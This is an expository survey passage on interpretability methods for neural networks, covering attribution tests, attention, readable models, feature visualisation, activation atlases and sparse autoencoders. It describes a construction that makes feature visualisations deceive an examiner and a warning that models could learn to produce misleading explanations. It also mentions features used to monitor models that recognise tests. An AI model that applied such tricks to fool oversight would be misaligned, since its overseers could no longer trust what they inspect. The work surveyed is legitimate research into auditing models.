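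On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, removing 90% of the pixels at random cut an existing network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%. A network retrained on the same damaged images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the images were unlike those the first network had been trained on.

The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of pixels and retraining. A lower figure means the method was better at finding informative pixels. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

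| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% |
| Edges | 65.9% | 44.3% |
| Top-ranked by gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| Top-ranked by integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% |
| Top-ranked by guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% |
| Top-ranked by VarGrad, using gradients | 10.4% | 9.2% |

Three of the best-known methods did worse than random removal, partly because they treated pixels with strongly negative scores as unimportant. When the team squared the scores, so that these pixels also counted as important, the methods did slightly better than random removal.

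VarGrad was far better. It adds noise to the image 15 times, calculates a map each time, and scores each pixel by how much its value varies across the maps. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy maps, did about as well. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages them without squaring, was no use. On Birdsnap, networks still reached 65% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but they noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels whose neighbours presumably held much the same information.

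ROAR also has weaknesses. It measures a retrained network, which may rely on different pixels from the network under study. If two parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy will not fall until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if exactly the pixels showing a bird are removed, the network can use the shape of the gap to identify the bird.

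Later tests suggest that the shape of a map affects its score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks trained on small photographs lost no accuracy until integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had removed 70% of the pixels. GradCAM did much better, and the paper suggests that its smooth maps may have given it an advantage. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised that method's score to GradCAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. VarGrad's lead may therefore come partly from clearing whole regions, although blur seems unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

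The plain gradient passed the sanity checks but failed ROAR. Although its map depends on what the network has learned, the pixels it ranks highest are not the ones a network most needs.

### The dispute over attention

Networks that processed language seemed to come with a built-in explanation. Most used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the words' vectors. Researchers highlighted the heavily weighted words in a text and often treated them as the reason for the output.

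In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. They argued that if so, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, was weak. τ is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 in networks that classified film reviews and about 0.1 in networks that separated hockey posts from baseball posts. Comparing attention with the effect of deleting each word gave similarly low figures. These recurrent networks read each text in both directions, so the vector for each word also depended on the words around it. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

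Changing the attention weights often had little effect too. One review called a film a "waste of time", and the network gave it a 1% chance of being positive, with most of the attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and left the output at 1%. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. A likely reason is that the recurrent network mixes information between words before attention is applied. If the vectors for "waste" and "was" both already encode the negative sentiment, it hardly matters which gets the weight.

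The exceptions fit this account. In hospital notes, a few words usually identify a patient with diabetes, and moving attention away from them did change the model's diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak agreement but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that calculates them and searched for a new set for each text separately. They had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. It was also unsurprising that many weightings gave the same answer, since the film reviews averaged 179 words and the output was a single number.

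The reply offered better-controlled tests. The simplest forced the network to weight every word equally. On two tasks that sorted news items by topic, this barely reduced performance, so attention could not have been contributing much. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the network finds, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

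They then took attention weights from one network and imposed them on a much simpler one that processes each word in isolation. If the weights identify the words that matter, they should help the simpler network too.

| Weights imposed on the simpler network | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From ordinary trained attention | 0.753 | 0.905 |
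| From a network trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from their fairest version of the original challenge. They trained a complete network with a loss that rewarded both matching another network's outputs and making its own attention as different as possible. On film reviews, this produced an equally accurate network with clearly different attention, though the difference was smaller than Jain and Wallace had achieved by working text by text. But when training made the attention even more different, the resulting weights guided the simpler network poorly on three of the four tasks, so ordinary attention had picked up real information about which words matter.

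Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention can provide a plausible explanation of an output, but anyone who wants the one true explanation has reason to be cautious, because two networks can produce the same outputs with different attention. Jain and Wallace had made a similar point, and it is the one that matters for checking whether a system is safe. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached the same conclusion after altering the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They found that attention was a noisy guide to importance, and that gradients often better predicted which weights would affect the output.

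Recent papers still differ on whether attention explains a model's output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word. In difficult cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model broke the rule and 1.2% when it obeyed, while "do not" received 0.6% either way. Attention did not distinguish success from failure, and the paper treats it as a sign of where information is routed, not of how the model uses it.

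### The case against explaining black boxes

Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black box models was a mistake wherever decisions seriously affect people's lives. She used "black box" to mean a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a trade secret, and "explanation" mostly to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

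She argued that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it is right 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are false, and the user cannot tell which.

An imitation can also match a model's outputs but calculate them differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The formula depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But age and criminal history, which most such tools use, are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate a tool that does not. Rudin argued that the formula could not show what COMPAS calculates, and did not claim to know this herself.

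Other explanations are accurate but contain too little information. Rudin showed that, for a photograph of a husky, the saliency map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

She also described the problems officials face when they cannot see how a model works. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspected that many do not know it is missing. The tool also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

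Her alternative was to build models that are readable from the start. She denied that this usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

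Her main exhibit is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They look like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found them by searching for the list that minimises

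(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, adding another rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

A related algorithm produces scoring systems like those doctors use. One adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about a person's age and past arrests. A total of −1 means an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years, and 4 means 95.3%.

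Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task. She saw profit as the main obstacle, since a company can't charge much for a three-line model that anyone can copy.

Rudin's argument about fidelity applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which imitate the network. A gradient, by contrast, is a true fact about the network itself, though often not the fact the user wanted. We can learn little about neural networks from the COMPAS comparison because, as Rudin acknowledged, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it might be perfectly readable if its owner published it.

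### Prototypes and small trees

Rules like those about age and arrests don't work for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin thought designers could still make image models partly readable without losing accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues, also at Duke, presented an example called ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of birds in its training images, much as a birdwatcher might point to a wing bar.

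An ordinary convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. ProtoPNet has learned a set of prototypes, vectors of the same kind. For each prototype, it finds the closest patch in the new image and converts the distance into a similarity score. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image so a person can look at it. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to the same network's without prototypes, and several ProtoPNets combined came close to the best deep networks.

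*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the models that followed, explains that people count ProtoPNet as readable because its last step is a simple sum and its decision rests entirely on the prototypes. But ProtoPNet measures the distance between image patches and prototypes using vectors from an ordinary, unreadable network, so a user can see that two patches matched without knowing whether colour or shape made them match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore added a method to explain the prototypes, which brings back some of the problem that ProtoPNet was meant to avoid.

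Another approach keeps the ordinary network but changes the training objective. In *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), Wu, Hughes and colleagues trained networks so that a small decision tree could imitate them. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions, and a person can work through a small one by hand, a property Lipton called simulatability.

Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty, λ × Ω(W), where W is the network's weights. To calculate Ω, the program fits a decision tree to the network's predictions and averages the number of tests the tree applies to each example. The larger λ is, the more training favours networks whose predictions a short tree can reproduce.

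Training needs gradients, but the length of a tree has no usable gradient, because a tiny change in a weight either leaves the tree unchanged or alters it abruptly. The team therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the tree's length from the weights, and used the gradient of that estimate.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, data from patients with sepsis or HIV, and speech recordings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. When they allowed only short trees, their networks typically scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with standard penalties. On the artificial data, the smallest tree recovered the rule the team had used to generate the labels.

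A sepsis specialist found the decision trees useful. The tree for predicting who would need a ventilator used measures of breathing, which made sense. The tree for predicting deaths put some young patients without organ failure at high risk and some with it at low risk, which led the team to consider what the data had left out.

The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. Rudin's complaint applies here too, because the tree's decision differs from the network's in the remaining cases. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), kept the same measure of complexity.

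### Whether readable models could do hard tasks

These results mattered to people at CHAI because they bore on whether a powerful system could ever be readable. In 2020 Daniel Filan, a doctoral student there, cited the work on small trees as evidence that engineers might train networks to be transparent with little loss of performance, but Rohin Shah disagreed.

Shah thought that people who promised both readability and accuracy were working on simple tasks with few inputs. He was happy to use readable models for those tasks, but he doubted that the approach would extend to image classifiers or speech recognition, let alone to a system with human-level abilities. His example was the speech task from Wu and colleagues' paper, which involves only deciding whether a sound is a stop consonant such as "b" or "g". He said the neural network scored an AUC of about 0.95 and the decision tree about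 0.75.

The gap in the paper is smaller. An appendix reports 0.867 for a decision tree trained on its own and 0.917 to 0.962 for the networks. Shah's point still holds in a weaker form, because the tree did worse than the networks even on a task much easier than transcribing a sentence. ProtoPNet is a partial counterexample, because it worked on photographs but only its final steps are readable.

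Filan conceded that the method did not work especially well, but said that it was the first of its kind and that few people had tried. He argued more broadly that training can end in many different networks with nearly the same accuracy, so a suitable penalty might steer it towards a readable one. Shah compared this to reasoning that because there are many professional basketball players, some must be short. Filan answered that some have been, such as Muggsy Bogues, at 1.60 metres. The two also disagreed about how many resources it would take to fully understand a large network.

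### Limits on attribution, and readable language models

The doubts about attribution later gained mathematical support. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim studied methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. They proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, a user who infers from these scores how the output responds to changes in a feature may do no better than guessing.

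The earlier example of saturation, with a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, shows how this can happen when two other functions are set beside it:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score for x | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls by 1 per unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

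Completeness forces the score to be 1 in every case, because the output has gone from 0 to 1. One therefore cannot tell from the score whether a bit more of x would raise the output, lower it or do nothing, which is what a borrower needs to know when asking whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and his co-authors recommended deciding first what question the explanation has to answer, and noted that running the model on altered inputs may then work better than an elaborate attribution method. The theorem does not cover every method. The plain gradient, for instance, gives the right answer in all three rows, though only for small changes.

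Researchers have since tried training language models for readability too. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which leaves far fewer paths to trace. For simple Python tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the team could reduce the model to a handful of units and connections and explain what each one did.

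As Shah had expected, there was a trade-off between readability and capability. At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, which gives Filan's side some support. However, the researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and these models needed far more compute to train and run than ordinary ones of equal ability. They also reported early attempts to use a sparse model as a readable stand-in for parts of an existing one. Like any other explanation, such a stand-in would have to be tested for whether it computes what the original computes.

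## What does a unit or a layer in an image network respond to?

Another line of research looks for the inputs that activate a given part of the network, rather than tracing one decision back to the input as attribution does. Its best-known results around 2019 came from Chris Olah and a changing group of co-authors, who published in *Distill*, an online journal with interactive diagrams.

They studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Like other convolutional networks, it applies the same detectors at every position in an image. A detector and its copies at all positions form a channel, and a layer can have hundreds of channels.

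### Drawing an image that activates a unit

Feature visualisation uses gradients, as training does, but it holds the weights fixed and changes the image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the method:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record a, the activation of the chosen unit.
3. For every pixel value x, calculate the gradient ∂a/∂x.
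4. Replace x with x + η·∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size.
5. Repeat. The team used 2,560 steps.

The target can also be a whole channel or a category's score. For categories, the team raised the raw score instead of the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other categories less likely.

Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. The operations that shrink the grid of activations between layers appear to be part of the cause, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

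One remedy is to alter the image before each step by shifting it by up to 16 pixels, enlarging or shrinking it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that activates the unit only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's grid then loses its effect, while a curve or an eye still activates the unit.

The other remedy changes how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up large shapes to fine ones that make up grain. The program adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that the fine ones change more slowly. It also separates colours that usually vary together. The same images still score highest, but the search tends to reach different ones. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether this only sped up the search or also steered it towards more natural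 pictures.

Stronger constraints produce better-looking images. If a second network, trained to produce realistic photographs, generates the image, the result can look almost real. But then nobody can be sure which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short post announcing the article, the pictures showed that early layers detect edges and that later layers use these to detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

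### Synthetic images or photographs?

A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. Photographs provide varied examples, including ones that activate the unit only moderately. However, they mix what activates the unit with what merely appears alongside it. If every dog in the collection stands on grass, researchers can't tell from the top photographs whether a unit responds to dogs or to grass. Olah's team argued that a synthetic image can separate the two, because the program adds only what raises the activation.

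A single synthetic image can also mislead. For one unit, the program produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. The team then generated several images together, with a term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. The photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

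*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn from synthetic images and from photographs. Participants saw examples for a channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

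The synthetic images are informative, but photographs, which take less work to obtain, did better. The test may favour photographs somewhat, because its questions also used photographs, taken from the extremes of the same collection. It also doesn't show what happens when a cause and its usual companion appear separately, which was the main argument for synthetic images.

### Combining pictures with attribution

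Feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to, but not whether the unit mattered to a decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined it with attribution to show both.

The first step is a "semantic dictionary". For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the program lists the most active units at a chosen position and shows a picture of what each unit responds to instead of its number. A reader then sees floppy ears, a snout and fur. The team preferred pictures to words because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

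The next step is to score each unit's contribution to the output as a × ∂y/∂a, where a is the unit's activation and y is the network's output for a category. For example, a floppy-ear unit with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 contributes about 1.5 to "Labrador retriever". The units scored this way are closer to ideas than the pixels scored in a saliency map. The method can also score how much units in one hidden layer contribute to units in another.

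A layer has tens of thousands of activations, too many for anyone to read, so the team grouped them with non-negative matrix factorisation. The program writes the activations as a table, A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates A as the product P × Q of two much smaller tables with no negative numbers. P records how strongly each group is present at each position, and Q records which channels belong to each group. A handful of groups can summarise the layer, but the program must calculate new groups for every image.

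Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledged that many attribution methods were unreliable. They trusted attribution scores most between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. They hoped people could use such displays to train models to make decisions for the right reasons, but warned that a model might learn to produce misleading displays.

### The Activation Atlas

These displays explain one image at a time. On 6 March 2019, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which introduced the Activation Atlas, a map of what a whole layer represents. They compared neurons to letters, which teach people less about English than words do. The atlas therefore shows combinations of neurons that often occur together.

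They built it in four steps:

1. Collect. Run one million random ImageNet training images through InceptionV1. From each image, record the activations at one random position, which gives a vector of, for example, 512 numbers.
2. Lay out. Use UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors near each other, to arrange the million vectors on a flat map.
3. Average. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
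4. Visualise. Use feature visualisation to draw an image for each average, and label it with the category it most supports.

The last step needed a small change to the usual objective, which rewards any image that produces large activations along the target vector. The team multiplied this objective by a measure of the angle between the image's activations and the target, so that the image had to match the target combination of neurons as well as produce large activations along it.

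In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill the top left. Below them come fur and backs, then legs standing on ground, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and water. Other areas show text, fruit and people. The people have a uniform skin colour, and the team suspected that this reflected the training photographs. Sand and water are separate in this layer, but in a later one they merge into a single image that supports the label "sandbar".

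### Predicting mistakes from the map

The most convincing part of the work is a test of whether people could use the atlas to predict mistakes. The team made smaller atlases for pairs of similar categories and looked for odd differences.

In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic object appeared on the scuba side. By itself, this object most strongly supported "steam locomotive", so the network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball.

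This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale could make the network classify it as a shark. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". Adding noodles to a frying pan was less effective at changing the network's answer to "wok". In hindsight, the researchers thought this made sense because the noodles had shown a smaller difference in attribution on the map.

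They then tried sets of ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant category. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the team could also choose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that it did more than cover up the original object.

People looked at the map, predicted a mistake that nobody had told them about, and were often right. This is better evidence than a picture that merely looks sensible. However, Carter and colleagues noted that patches optimised by a computer fool a network far more reliably than patches found this way. They also said that not every comparison between categories reveals a patch that works, and that they had tested only one network.

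### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas contains only activations that occurred in the sample, so a rare response may be missing. It may also be lost in the average of a crowded cell. This is a serious gap for anyone with CHAI's concerns, because the atlas of a system that rarely misbehaves could show nothing alarming.

Changing the layout algorithm or grid size can change the atlas, and the same feature may appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers. Atlases of two slightly different models are also hard to compare. Some paths across an atlas look meaningful, such as one from a single fruit to many, but the team did not know whether they corresponded to anything similar in the original space of hundreds of dimensions.

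### When the pictures mislead

The pictures are vivid, so it is easy to read too much into them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports three tests of them. Its co-authors include Blair Bilodeau and Been Kim, who had also worked on the impossibility theorems for attribution.

First, they built networks that deceive the method. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and connected the units like this, with k a very large number:

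B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A copies the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A copies the doughnut unit. A's visualisation therefore shows doughnuts, although in photographs A responds only to feathers. The trick works because synthetic images are easy to distinguish from photographs at every step, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. The team used it to scramble the visualisations for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, which lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. A company could in principle use the trick to mislead an outside examiner.

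The second test used an ordinary, unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories and 1 is the similarity between photographs from the same category. The synthetic images scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. The test covered synthetic images for last-layer units, whose meaning is known, so it is indirect evidence about such images for units in the middle of the network.

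The third part is a proof. At best, feature visualisation finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and these reveal little about the inputs in between. For example, x and x¹⁰ both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.35. Someone who knows only the two extremes cannot tell whether the output at 0.9 is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem affects neural networks in general, so the pictures don't guarantee anything about the response to inputs between the extremes.

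The pictures can still be useful without a guarantee, since participants in the test by Borowski and colleagues scored well above chance with them. Geirhos's team advised using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods. Carter's team had done this when they tried the baseball on real photographs.

### Neurons with several meanings

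A more basic difficulty is that a neuron may not have a single meaning. In 2017, Olah's team found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. The *Building Blocks* article called such neurons "poly-semantic". Labeling this neuron a "cat detector" would be wrong, and so would any explanation based on that label.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents cats as the direction (1, 0), foxes as (0, 1) and cars as (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron then responds to both cats and cars. Superposition works as long as few features are present at once.

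A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a second, small network that researchers train on a layer's activations while leaving the original network unchanged. For an activation vector x, it calculates

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here z is a list of feature strengths, often 16 to 64 times as long as x. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x by adding up these directions. Training minimises

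‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

In the two-neuron example, the activation (0.71, 0.71) could represent a car at strength 1, or a cat and a fox at strength 0.71 each. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly. The strengths add up to 1 for the car and 1.42 for the cat and fox. The autoencoder favors the smaller total, so it represents the activation as a car, which would be wrong if the photograph contained a cat and a fox.

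*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the network that Olah's group had studied. One neuron there responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover feature that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton raised λ, the leftover feature weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the leftover feature was a fault of the autoencoder. The method also found detectors for curve orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton presented these results as examples, not as a systematic test.

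Bozoukov (2025) extended this work to the network's later layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) used features to steer the output of an image generator. Someone still has to work out what each feature means. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at the images that activate a feature most strongly may fail when the feature isn't tied to one part of the picture.

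### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Doubts about the method grew as researchers compared it with simpler ones.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, formerly of CHAI, tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. A simple linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of disguised request that were not in its training data. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of request. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

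The autoencoder did help the team find a fault in their data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in irrelevant formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such faults about as well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are real. They made artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all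 common ones, so sparse autoencoders, like the atlas, are weak at capturing rare features.

The team then trained autoencoders on real language models, with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at or kept close to random values. If the usual tests measure what an autoencoder has learned, these autoencoders should score much worse on them.

| Test (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
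|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well explanations of features predict when they activate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result resembles the earlier finding that some saliency maps changed little when researchers randomized the network's weights. It means that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that trained autoencoders find something real, though it doesn't prove that they find nothing real. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder can function well even if its features aren't reproducible.

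Researchers still use sparse autoencoders for exploration. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind study, called them "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses about a model. *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses them to investigate transcripts in which its models behave worryingly. Researchers look for features that were active during the behaviour, such as ones related to distress or to recognising a test, and can then use those features to monitor other conversations.

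Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judging the two preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74% correct, compared with 95% for ordinary features).

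## Does a network represent concepts that people can name?

With feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders, researchers have to work out what each feature means. Other methods start with a concept that a person has chosen, such as stripes, doors or nouns. Researchers use labelled examples to run a simple test for that concept in the network's activations. The test gives a numerical score, which they can compare across layers and networks and with the score expected by chance. But these methods can only find concepts that someone thought to label.

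### One unit at a time

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for concepts in the single units of image classifiers. They merged several collections of photographs in which people had marked and named more than 1,000 things, including objects, parts of objects, materials and textures. For each unit, their method has four steps:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
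2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its photograph and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Measure how well that region overlaps with the labelled region for each concept.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Here M is the region where the unit is highly active, L is the region labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the photographs. If a unit is highly active on 100 pixels, a lamp covers 150, and the two regions share 50, then the union is 200 pixels and the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25.

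The team counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low: two regions of 100 pixels each exceed it if they share 8 pixels. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The team also gave each unit only its highest-scoring label, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars would count as a detector for whichever scored higher.

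To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each unit in a version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise places such as kitchens. They considered only units that people could describe consistently. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 37%, compared with 82%, because the collection had too few names for the simple patterns found there. Some labels were also too specific. The program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and only the person's label would suggest that the unit also responds to window blinds.

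The team also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the activation space at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo such a rotation, so the network's accuracy stays the same. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore lined up many concepts with single units, although the loss function did not reward this.

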